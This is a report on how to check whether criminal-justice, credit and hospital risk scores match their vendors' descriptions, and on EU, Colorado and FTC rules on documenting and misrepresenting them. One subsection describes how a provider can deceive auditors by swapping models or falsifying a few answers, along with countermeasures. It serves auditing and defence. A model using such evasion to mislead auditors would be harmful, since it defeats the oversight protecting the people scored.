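Neither idea would have helped Loomis. Draft Rule 707 covers only evidence presented at trial. Under Rule 1101, the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply to sentencing, probation or bail decisions, so the hearsay rule doesn't keep scores out of those decisions either. The federal rules also don't bind state courts, where judges see most COMPAS scores. A state that copied Rule 707 would have to extend it beyond trials to cover the main uses of risk scores.

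A law against trade-secret privilege could reach further, because Rule 1101 applies the rules on privilege at every stage of a case. Representative Mark Takano first introduced such a bill, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, in 2019. It would stop companies from using trade secrets to keep evidence from defendants in federal criminal cases and would set testing standards for forensic software. It does not appear to have become law. The testing standards are for software that analyzes evidence, such as FST, so they would not cover a score like COMPAS. The ban on trade-secret claims is broader and might apply at a federal sentencing, although a defendant would still need some right to demand the information.

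A 2019 Idaho law requires pretrial risk assessment tools to be transparent and opens the records used to build and validate them to public inspection. Defendants can review the calculations behind their own scores, and developers cannot claim a trade secret to block a request for evidence in a criminal case. Loomis had asked for much the same thing, but his case concerned sentencing, and the Idaho law covers only tools used before trial.

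## What each way of checking can prove

Risk-assessment software is normally deterministic, meaning the same answers, entered into the same version with the same settings, always produce the same score. One confirmed mismatch is therefore enough to refute a description of it. If a guide implies a raw score of 0.10 for a set of answers and the program gives 0.40, the guide is wrong about that program, however many other scores match. Confirming the mismatch is the hard part, because a tester who uses the wrong arrest count, software version or norm group can also find a mismatch when the guide is correct.

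Matching scores are much weaker evidence than a mismatch. Suppose a guide describes a deduction of 0.05 for every year of age, but the program stops deducting at 60. A thousand matching scores from people under 60 would not reveal this. Matches prove a description only when they cover every possible combination of answers. Checking every combination is feasible for a short questionnaire like OxRec's, which has 2.9 million, but not for most software.

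Only a large enough sample of outcomes can contradict a claim about accuracy, such as an AUC of .70. An AUC of .70 allows for many wrong predictions, so one low-scoring person who reoffends does not contradict the claim.

| Method | Access needed | Gap it can reveal | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order test | Released scores and inputs | Formula or table gap, implementation error | An input is missing from the data |
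| Transparent copy | Released scores and inputs, ideally outcomes | Signs of a formula gap | One input stands in for another |
| External validation | Scores and later outcomes | Accuracy gap | Different patients, defendants or definitions |
| Conformance test | Permission to run the program, and a full specification | Formula or table gap, implementation error | Wrong version or settings |
| Source-code review | The code, ideally in a form that runs | The cause of a mismatch, including rare faults | A fault that never affects a real score |
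| Request by the person scored | One person's inputs and result | Wrong inputs, or a contradictory explanation | The person sees a different score from the one the decision-maker used |

### Order tests

An order test uses only the direction in which each input is supposed to move the score. If youth and prior offenses both raise the score, a younger person with more offenses should never score lower than an otherwise identical older person with fewer. The tester doesn't need to know the weights, because a single confirmed violation rules out every formula that follows those directions.

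The test works best when the tester has every input, as with the conversion of raw scores into deciles, where the raw score is the only input. It can fail badly when inputs are missing. Van Woerkom and colleagues also applied it to the COMPAS risk scores, using five facts from the Broward data: age, age at first arrest, sex, number of earlier offenses and whether the person had a partner. Almost none of the 11,671 records passed. Taken at face value, this would mean that COMPAS scores are inconsistent for nearly everyone.

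The researchers blamed missing inputs instead. In their invented example, a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offense is in decile 5, while a 25-year-old woman with two is in decile 4. The scores may be correct if the older woman has a serious drug problem and the younger woman a milder one. They look contradictory without that information, and the Broward data contain no answers about drugs.

The lower-edge test of COMPAS's age formula reduces this problem by including only people who probably have the best possible answers to the missing questions.

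### Transparent copies

Researchers who have a file of scores but can't run the program can train a model to reproduce the scores. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) built models that calculate the score by adding up a separate curve for each input. Each curve shows how much a given age or number of offenses adds to the score. They then trained a second model of the same form, on the same people, to predict what those people went on to do. Where the two models differ, the software may be giving an input more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

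They first tried this on scores whose workings were at least partly public. One was a simple formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon, which gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The copy, built from 126,457 stops with 40 recorded facts each, recovered these weights and gave every other fact a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the chance of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 facts about each person and said the score used eight of them. The copy relied on those eight and gave almost no importance to the rest, which included race and sex. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders have checked a risk score against its description and found that they matched.

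The COMPAS results were harder to interpret. Earlier offenses had nearly the same effect in the copy and the outcome model, but compared with recorded outcomes, the copy overestimated risk for black defendants and for women, and underestimated it for white defendants and for men. These differences are not in themselves documentation gaps, because Northpointe never promised that each input would have exactly the weight it has in Broward County's outcomes. For instance, the printed violence equation doesn't include sex, so it will overestimate women's risk if they reoffend less often than men with similar records.

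The copy also gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although the outcome model put them among the highest. This seems to conflict with Rudin and colleagues' finding that the lower edge of the same county's scores is highest for the youngest people. Both patterns could be real, because the copy's age curve also includes the average effect of the missing answers. If teenagers have fewer drug problems on record, their average score could be lower even though being young raises the score. The copy was also based on little data for this group, since only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20.

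Rudin and colleagues think the copy probably had the right form for COMPAS, but they make the general objection that no model fitted to ProPublica's limited set of inputs can give a valid account of the score.

Suppose, for example, that a program gives 2 points for a drug problem and ignores age. The released data don't record drug problems, but 60% of the 20-year-olds in them have one, compared with 20% of the 50-year-olds. The younger group therefore averages 1.2 points and the older group 0.4. A copy trained on these data will wrongly add 0.8 points for being 20 instead of 50, yet it will predict scores better than a copy that ignores age. Race can falsely appear to affect scores in the same way.

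Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. Two men might look identical in the data even though only one has a drug problem. If that man gets a higher score and is also more likely to be arrested again, the copy will underestimate his score and the outcome model will underestimate his risk. When important inputs are missing, the errors of the two models should rise and fall together. For COMPAS, the correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, which is small but clearly above zero. For the two police scores and one from the lender Lending Club, it was at most 0.03.

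The test can't detect an input that the software uses but that doesn't help predict the outcome. A correlation could also arise with no input missing if both models are too simple in the same way. For COMPAS, though, other evidence also suggests that inputs are missing. Every copy missed the true score by about 2 points on the scale of 1 to 10, whether it was a plain weighted sum or a much more flexible model. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98. More data of the same kind would hardly help, so the missing answers are the likelier cause. A copy that is typically off by two deciles can suggest what to look for in COMPAS, but it can't refute Northpointe's guide.

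### Many models for one set of scores

Even a copy that fits well may work differently from the original. Suppose that in a file of scores, everyone with a job has a diploma and everyone without a job lacks one. If a formula that adds 2 points for unemployment fits the scores perfectly, so does one that adds 2 points for a missing diploma, and so does one that adds 1 point for each. The formulas give different scores only to people who have a job or a diploma but not both, and the file contains nobody like that.

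Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the whole range of models that fit nearly as well as the best one, instead of picking a single model and treating it as the answer. For each model, they measure how much it relies on an input by shuffling that input among the people in the data:

reliance = error after shuffling ÷ error before shuffling

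A reliance of 1 means that the model doesn't need the input, and 2 means that its error doubles without it.

They applied this to the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 black and white defendants in Broward County, allowing models whose error was up to about 10% higher than a reference model's.

| Inputs shuffled | Reliance of the reference model | Range among models that fit well |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
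| Age, earlier offenses and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Some models reproduce the scores well without using race or sex. Others fit about as well, but their error would grow by as much as 56% if someone shuffled the race and sex data. Retraining the model without race and sex, a more common method, made the predictions slightly better, and a researcher who used only that method would have concluded that neither had any influence. The data do support a more modest conclusion, that the scores rely more on age, record and charge than on race and sex, because the ranges of reliance for the two groups of variables don't overlap.

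That conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-fitting models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, counting any unrecorded answers that stand in for them. Nobody outside the company can check this assumption. The study also treats race and sex together, so it gives no separate figure for race.

### External validation

External validation is the only one of these methods that tests whether predictions come true, and it can be done without knowing the formula. Because it doesn't examine the formula, it shows little about whether the software follows its description. A program with one wrong weight may rank people almost as well as the correct one, and a program may predict badly even if it follows its specification exactly.

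An AUC below the vendor's figure often does not mean that the software differs from its description. The studies of Epic's sepsis score showed that the AUC of unchanged software can vary widely with the definition of the outcome, the time window and the mix of patients. The result can also be low by chance. In a study of 100 people who were arrested again and 100 who were not, an AUC of .70 has a margin of error of about .07 either way by a standard formula, so a result of .65 would not contradict a vendor's figure of .70.

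Validation may also omit the figure users depend on. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, only one of the Dutch probation service's three tools for sexual offenses, the STATIC-99R, had been tested on Dutch offenders, using data from 1995 to 2002. Its AUC was 0.74, but the test didn't cover calibration. The tool may therefore rank men reasonably well, but nobody knows whether those it labels "high" reoffend at the rate the label implies.

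### Conformance tests

A conformance test resolves many of the questions that released scores leave open, because the tester chooses the inputs. In the example above, entering data for one unemployed person with a diploma is enough to tell the rival formulas apart.

If the tester picks cases at random, the number needed depends on how often the fault changes the result. Let *p* be the share of cases it affects. One random case escapes the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases all escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching the fault, that probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

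n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Share of results affected | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 21% (OxRec, category for general reoffending) | 13 |
| 5.8% (OxRec, category for violent reoffending) | 51 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Thirteen random combinations of answers would therefore probably have exposed a wrong category in OxRec. Someone could have worked through them in an afternoon with a spreadsheet. A tester using real cases might have needed more or fewer.

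Comparing the percentages would have been even quicker. The program's probability was never exactly right, although the error sometimes rounded to zero, so a single comparison with the original formula, to enough decimal places, would have shown a mismatch. A careful tester would have compared results for several people, including one who had spent years in prison, to expose the programming faults as well as the two inputs left out on purpose.

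In general, testers should compare the least rounded output they can get, since a wrong weight often leaves the label unchanged.

A tester also needs fewer cases if they are well chosen rather than random. A tester could try nearly every weight in OxRec's questionnaire in a few dozen cases by starting with one invented person and changing one answer at a time. This works because OxRec's formula is a weighted sum. The method would be less reliable for a large collection of decision trees like Epic's newer model, where an answer may matter only in combination with several others.

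If 299 random cases all match, the tester can be 95% confident that the program errs in less than 1% of similar cases. At OxRec's rate of use, a 1% error rate would still mean 435 incorrect assessments a year.

The main obstacle is access. Without the weights, an outsider can test only general properties, such as whether a score falls steadily with age. Northpointe has said that its client agencies can see all the scoring logic, and the University of Michigan tested Epic's model as a licensed customer and published the results. But licenses differ, and a client allowed to see the formula isn't necessarily free to publish what it finds or let an outsider run test cases. Under the inspection that Cybergenetics offered in the *Pickett* case, the expert could not have run the program, so a conformance test would have been impossible.

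### Source code and personal requests

A failed conformance test shows that something is wrong, but usually not why. The Dutch inspectors could explain OxRec's faults because they had the code. Code reviewers can also find rules that almost never apply. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would take about 30,000 random tests to find, but may be obvious to a reviewer who reads the line that causes it.

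Code review also produces false alarms. Some faults are in code that no real case reaches, and others hardly change the results, as with the hidden step in New York's DNA software. Reviewers also have to confirm that the version they are reading is the one in use.

The person being scored has the least access to the software but often knows the inputs best. Rudin and colleagues mention documented cases of people who received wrong COMPAS scores because their criminal history data were wrong. Examining the program would not have found those errors, because the program may have worked correctly.

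People can learn little about the formula from one person's result, but they can learn more by pooling several. If a score is a plain sum of five inputs, each multiplied by an unknown weight, the results of five people with sufficiently different inputs are enough to solve for the weights. They can then test the weights on a sixth person's score. If it doesn't fit, either an input is wrong or the score is not a plain sum. This method requires the value of every input, so it wouldn't work if a company reveals the questionnaire answers but not how it combines them into subscales.

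### Auditing a provider that might cheat

All these calculations assume that the program treats test cases the same way as real ones. Recent research on audits drops that assumption. Most of it concerns fairness, measured as the gap between two groups in the share of favorable decisions, but the reasoning also applies to checking software against its documentation.

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) considers a company that passes an audit with one model and then uses another, which agrees with the first only on the cases the auditor checked. Suppose there are 1,000 loan applicants in two groups of 500, each with a 40% approval rate. The auditor checks 200 applicants and finds no gap between the groups' approval rates. By the paper's formula, the company could then switch to a model with a gap of at least 60 percentage points without changing any of those 200 decisions.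 Checking more decisions reduces the possible gap but doesn't remove it until the auditor has checked every decision whose change would widen the gap. The paper also cites a proof that, against a sufficiently flexible model, no strategy for choosing which cases to check does better than random sampling.

This is a worst case, in which the company can decide about each person separately. A weighted sum can't do that, because changing a weight affects everyone who gave the same answer. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to real types of model, the gap it could create was always smaller than in theory. Simple risk scores are therefore easier to audit than complex ones, even when both are secret.

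A provider might also change its answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that hiding an excess gap of 1 percentage point in a balanced audit of 400 people takes only two false answers. An auditor who includes 20 cases with known true answers has only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the false answers. The researchers propose making the provider answer many more questions than the audit needs, then using a cryptographic method to retrieve a selection of the answers without the provider learning which ones. To hide the gap reliably, the provider has to falsify far more answers, which makes it easier to catch.

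Prior knowledge also helps. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes an audit in which the auditor defines in advance which models would be plausible for the task and compares the provider's answers with those models. A published formula narrows the possibilities to one, which is a good reason to publish it even if few people will read it.

In the cases described so far, no vendor or agency is known to have shown testers a different program from the one in use. The mismatches between software and description came from omissions, mistakes and undisclosed changes, which ordinary tests can catch.

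### Proof of which model ran

A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof may eventually let a vendor prove what its software did without revealing the weights. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. An applicant could prove that they earn less than the limit without disclosing their income.

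For a risk score, the vendor would first publish a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each score would then come with a proof that the program had calculated it from the person's answers using those weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the recipient runs a short program to check the result and the proof, and accepts or rejects them. This would stop a vendor from changing the formula unnoticed, as New York's laboratory did.

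Such proofs take a long time to produce for large models. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing system took 147.7 seconds to prove a short answer that the language model GPT-2 had produced in less than a tenth of a second. The paper's own method is up to 6.8 times faster. Most risk scores use much smaller models. *ZK-SR117* (2026) applies the approach to a credit score with four inputs, using 409,905 real mortgage records, to prove summary figures about fair lending. *ZKBoost* (2026) also proves that a model made of decision trees was trained on a particular set of data by the stated procedure.

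A valid proof would not have exposed OxRec's faults. If the probation service had committed to its faulty program, every wrong percentage would have come with a correct proof that this program had produced it. Someone would still have had to compare the committed program with the published formula. A proof also cannot establish that the answers fed into the program were true. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about proofs of audit results, which show that the auditor calculated correctly but not that the figures came from the real model.

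The method could have an unexpected benefit for COMPAS, however, because systems like the one Sanjaya and colleagues describe hide a model's weights but not its structure. To use one, Northpointe would have to reveal whether age enters the violence score as a straight line or a curve.

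## What regulators require and punish

Checking whether software matches its vendor's description requires access to the software and a reason to look, and regulators can provide both. They can require vendors to document a score accurately before selling it, and they can punish vendors afterwards for describing it falsely. The European Union relies mainly on the first approach for AI systems, while American authorities have mostly used the second.

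### What the EU AI Act makes vendors write down

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that estimates for law enforcement whether someone will reoffend, and software that rates people's creditworthiness. A hospital warning score can also count as high-risk if it is part of a regulated medical device. The main duties fall on the provider, which is the company or agency that develops the system. An agency that programs its own score, as the Dutch probation service did, can be both provider and user.

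The first of the two main documents a provider must write is the instructions for use, which go to the buyer. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists their minimum contents. The provider must state the system's purpose, the accuracy it found in testing, the accuracy a buyer can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must be "complete" and "correct".

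Because the instructions must be "correct", a false statement in them is a breach even if it has harmed nobody. But the list of required contents does not include a formula, so a vendor can leave it out. If Northpointe had to follow these rules, its easiest response to the criticism of its age formula would be to delete the equation. It would still have to help users interpret the scores, which might mean telling them how sharply the violence score falls in the late teens.

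The rule on accuracy is stricter. Epic's first information sheet for its sepsis score would probably not have met it, because the AUC depended heavily on how sepsis was defined and on the time window, and Epic could have foreseen that.

The second document is the technical documentation, a longer file that Article 11 requires. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, including the "general logic" of the algorithms, the relevance of the parameters, the training data and any relevant changes during the system's life. The provider must explain why its accuracy measures suit the system. If users read a score as a percentage, for example, an AUC alone would be hard to defend, because AUC does not measure calibration. The file must also contain test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

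"General logic" could mean a full equation or a sentence saying that the score is a weighted sum of age and criminal history. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Brussels research center CERRE, explains that the rules are so loose because the Act covers so many techniques and uses that it is hard to write useful criteria that fit them all. Technical standards should eventually add detail, but they are running late.

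The table applies these duties to faults from the earlier cases. Most of those cases arose outside the EU, so the table shows only how such rules would work.

| Fault | Relevant duty | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The printed formula is wrong (COMPAS) | Correct instructions, though a formula is optional | Comparing scores with the formula |
| The program departs from the formula (OxRec) | Test logs and signed reports | Testing the installed program on cases with known answers |
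| The accuracy figure does not carry over to a new site (Epic) | Expected accuracy, and what could affect it | Testing on the buyer's own patients |
| The developer adds an undisclosed step (New York's DNA software) | A description of relevant changes | Comparing the code or change log with the file |

In the OxRec case, the probation service could have filed the published formula, the studies behind it and an honestly reported AUC, even though the program computed something else. Only the test logs could have revealed this, and only if someone had compared the program's results with the formula's. Annex IV does not specify that comparison. A signature on a test report makes someone answerable for it but does not ensure that the right test was run.

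In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch inspectors recommend that the service check that its software implements the algorithms correctly, and check again after any change. Such checks would be more likely to catch a wrong formula than a longer description of the general logic would.

### Who checks the file

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For most scores in this field, including reoffending and credit scores, the vendor carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration. A mistake that its own programmers missed could easily go undetected at this step. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, such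 as facial recognition. Software in medical devices follows the procedure for the device, which often involves an independent assessor.

After the sale, oversight passes to national market surveillance authorities, which can inspect products and order companies to correct them. The amended Article 11 requires vendors to write the technical file for these authorities and for outside assessors. Buyers receive only the instructions. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can ask the market surveillance authority for documents they need, and the authority must request them from the vendor if necessary. The people being scored have no right to the file. If a decision based on an Annex III system seriously affects them, the Act lets them ask the system's user to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This adds to their right to an explanation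 under the GDPR, but neither right gives them access to the test logs.

*Article 74* also lets an authority see the source code, but only if it makes a reasoned request and two conditions are met. The authority must need the code to judge whether the system complies, and tests and audits based on the vendor's data and documentation must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". The authority must keep what it learns confidential.

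Testing first is sensible for faults as common as OxRec's. It works less well for rare faults, because the tests would probably miss them and the authority might conclude that it had no grounds to ask for the code.

Under the Act, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving false information to an authority, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures in each case. They may also submit a simplified version of the technical file, which outside assessors have to accept. These allowances are reasonable given a small firm's budget, but its scores can be just as wrong as a large firm's, and the authority would have less to check them against.

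### The postponed dates

Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand.

| System | When the duties start |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including reoffending and credit scores | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use | August 2, 2030 at the latest |
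| Other systems already on the market | Only after a significant change in design |

The European Union's stated reason is that the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance needlessly expensive.

The last row of the table could matter most for commercial scores. Whether the duties apply depends on when the first unit of a given type went on the market. A credit bureau that launches a score in November 2027 could keep selling it to new lenders for years without meeting these duties, as long as the design stayed the same. Correcting a mistyped weight would presumably not count as a significant change in design, so the rule should not discourage small repairs. But it gives vendors a reason to put off a thorough redesign, even if the old score has become inaccurate.

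The Dutch inspectors expect the Act to apply to OxRec from 2030, 12 years after the tool launched. The duties could start earlier if the probation service significantly redesigns the tool after December 2, 2027, for example by estimating new weights from Dutch data.

Organizations don't always write the documents that the law requires. The GDPR already required the service to assess the privacy risks of four tools, OxRec and three for sexual offenses, but the inspectors found that it had not done so for any of them.

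### Which scores count as AI

All of this applies only to software that meets the Act's definition of an AI system, and the Dutch case shows how uncertain it is whether a simple score does. OxRec and the probation service's three tools for sexual offenses, including the Static-99R, all turn answers about a person into an estimate of risk, but the inspectorate decided that only OxRec is AI.

The definition depends mainly on "inference", the ability to derive from input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The inspectorate reasoned that OxRec's developers had trained its formula on prisoners' records, labeled by whether and when each person reoffended, and called this supervised machine learning. It said people had devised the calculation rules for the other three tools.

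Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction unconvincing. The Act excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people, but they think this exception is meant for things like a database filter that finds last month's customers. The three tools also rest on statistical research, even though people wrote the final scoring rules. An earlier analysis by Gijs van Dijck, based on a draft of the Act, concluded that it would cover both OxRec and the Static-99.

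The argument for also excluding OxRec is that its developers chose the inputs and the form of the equation, and the computer only estimated the weights, whereas a neural network can learn combinations of inputs that nobody specified. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also just estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists call it machine learning. Whether a method is called machine learning seems to depend partly on who is using it.

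The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system lean toward a broad reading. They exclude very simple predictions, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but OxRec combines too many factors to fit that exception. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

A broad reading could extend the Act to much of the ordinary statistics used in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect people's freedom, even though the Act expressly lists reoffending predictions as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between the two readings, and warn that regulators in 27 countries may reach different answers.

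How a developer chose a score's weights is a poor test of whether the score needs checking for documentation gaps. Suppose one developer uses regression and gets 2 points for an earlier offense and 1 for unemployment, while a panel of experts picks the same numbers by hand. The two programs are identical. On the inspectorate's reasoning, the Act requires only the first developer to document and test its score. Yet if a programmer swapped the two weights by mistake, the harm would be the same in either program. OxRec's programming faults, for example, were unrelated to machine learning.

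### Colorado's law from 2027

Colorado's new statute, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), avoids the argument over what counts as AI by covering any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It would cover software with hand-picked weights as well as software with trained ones. The main exceptions are for basic tools such as calculators, and for spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

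The law replaces a more demanding one from 2024 that never took effect. The state first postponed the 2024 law to June 30, 2026, and the AI company xAI challenged it in court. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The governor signed the replacement on May 14. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) notes that the replacement drops the earlier requirement for impact assessments, in which companies would have had to examine a system's risks themselves.

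Colorado's new duties start on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says that xAI's pending challenge could delay them. A Trump administration executive order challenging state AI laws, mentioned in Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, adds to the uncertainty.

The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It does not cover criminal justice, so it probably won't apply to a score like COMPAS. It exempts most health-care organizations and the companies that work for them, which would normally exclude a hospital's sepsis score. Insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law on algorithms are also largely exempt. Of the kinds of score in the earlier cases, the law therefore covers mainly credit scores.

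A developer must give its customers a general statement of the system's intended uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations and instructions for use. The list does not include a formula or an accuracy figure. Developers may withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the customer if they withhold information the customer needs for its own disclosures.

The law is stronger on changes. A developer must notify customers of any update likely to affect the system's outputs in a way that matters for its use, including changes to parameters or default settings. It must also keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. A notification rule like this would have required a vendor to tell customers about a change like the undisclosed step in New York's DNA software. It would also cover a correction as large as OxRec's, because the law exempts bug fixes only if they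 don't materially change the results.

The law gives limited help to people whom the software has scored. Suppose a lender in Colorado refuses a woman a loan because its program gives too much weight to her address. Within 30 days, the lender must describe the part the software played and tell her how to find out the software's name, version and the kinds of data it used. She can have the address corrected if it is outdated, but not the weight the program gives it, because the law does not require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores".

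The person assessed can also ask for a human review of the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score, but the developer does not have to disclose the weights. A careful reviewer might overrule a strange result without learning that the program was faulty.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can still be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general may sue, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the budget year ending in mid-2027, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new work, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. That is enough to answer complaints but hardly enough to test whether lenders' software matches its documentation.

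The law gives vendors one reason to document intended uses carefully. If a decision involving the software breaks Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, the developer is liable only if the customer used the software in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. Vendors could respond by writing clearer warnings, but they could also write very narrow statements of purpose that protect them more than they inform the buyer.

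### Punishing false claims

American regulators can act against a false accuracy figure without a special AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can pursue companies for deceptive claims, including claims they lack adequate evidence for. States have similar laws. The best-known AI cases of this kind are from 2024 and 2025, and none concerns a score that forecasts a person's behavior or health.

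| Company and product | Claim | What the regulator alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text in an independent test | No accuracy claims without reliable evidence; notice to customers |
| Evolv, a weapons scanner | Detects weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons in schools and flagged harmless items | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
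| IntelliVision, facial recognition | No racial or gender bias; trained on millions of faces | No adequate evidence for the bias claim; trained on images of about 100,000 people | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of patients' records | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Must explain how it defines and calculates advertised figures |

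The FTC brought the first three cases and the Texas attorney general brought the fourth. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, but all four companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The Workado case is the most directly relevant to risk scores. The detector's 53% accuracy is little better than a coin toss when there are only two possible answers. According to the FTC, the company told customers that it had trained the detector on many kinds of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model was suited only to academic text. The high accuracy figure was deceptive because the company presented it as valid for material the model could not handle. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that tests a risk score on one population and advertises the result as what any buyer should expect. It would be harder to apply if the vendor had disclosed which sites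 and years its figure was based on.

The Pieces case is the closest match in setting because hospitals were relying on a vendor's accuracy figure. "Severe hallucination" meant a serious invented statement in a summary. The Texas attorney general did not publish a measured error rate to compare with the company's, so the case is weaker evidence of an accuracy gap than Workado's. The remedy is more useful because it required the company to explain how it calculated its figure. If Epic had been required to do the same for its AUC, hospitals would have learned that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes.

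The IntelliVision case resembles a dispute over whether a risk score works equally well for different groups. Evolv's scanner is the least like risk-assessment software, but its order was the only one of the four that let some buyers cancel their contracts. An agency that had bought a risk score because of a false figure might value that option more than a ban on future advertising.

Deception law applies only to what a company has told people, so a vendor that publishes no accuracy figures faces little risk under it. The misleading statement must also be important enough to affect a customer's decision. Northpointe could argue that no agency bought COMPAS because of an equation with hidden weights, and that its customers could see the full calculation anyway. Deception law may also not cover the Dutch probation service, since it was not selling OxRec to anyone.

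These settlements are also poor evidence of what regulators were doing by late 2026. In December 2025, the FTC withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, as part of the Trump administration's effort to reduce burdens on AI companies. The withdrawal showed that an order of this kind may not outlast a change of government. The FTC had not necessarily given up cases like Workado's, though, because the Rytr order was about how customers might misuse a tool rather than about a false accuracy figure.

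### Compensation under the EU's product liability rules

Fines and orders do not compensate people injured by a faulty score, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive may help some of them. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. In judging whether the product was defective, a court can consider how the company presented it, including its instructions.

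Two rules address software secrecy. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. In CK's case, by contrast, Dun & Bradstreet Austria could withhold its method for years without any court treating her account as correct.

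The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices in August 2028, a false accuracy figure in a device's instructions might trigger this presumption. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

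The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. The family of a patient who died after a sepsis score failed to raise an alert could therefore bring a claim, but they would have to answer the argument that doctors should have noticed the illness themselves.

Most people who may have been harmed by the scores in the earlier cases would get nothing under the directive. Purely financial loss does not count, so someone refused a loan or a phone contract could not claim. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves. Nor is a longer prison sentence, so a prisoner would have to show that the faulty score had caused an injury or a recognized psychological illness. The old rules from 1985 still apply to software that was already on the market,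 and they do not make clear whether software is a product.

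## Should vendors have to disclose more?

Most of these laws let a vendor sell a risk score without publishing its formula. Some researchers want governments to replace secret scores with open ones, at least in criminal justice. Vendors answer that secrecy protects the income that pays for their research, and that their customers can already see how the scores work. Some other critics think independent testing matters more than a published formula, and others think courts should not use the scores at all.

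### What secrecy protects

Rudin and colleagues oppose secret scores but describe the commercial argument for them fairly. They call COMPAS "a product of years of painstaking theoretical and empirical sociological study" and accept that companies invest in such work because the law protects it. If Northpointe had to publish its weights, a competitor could offer the same score without paying for the research.

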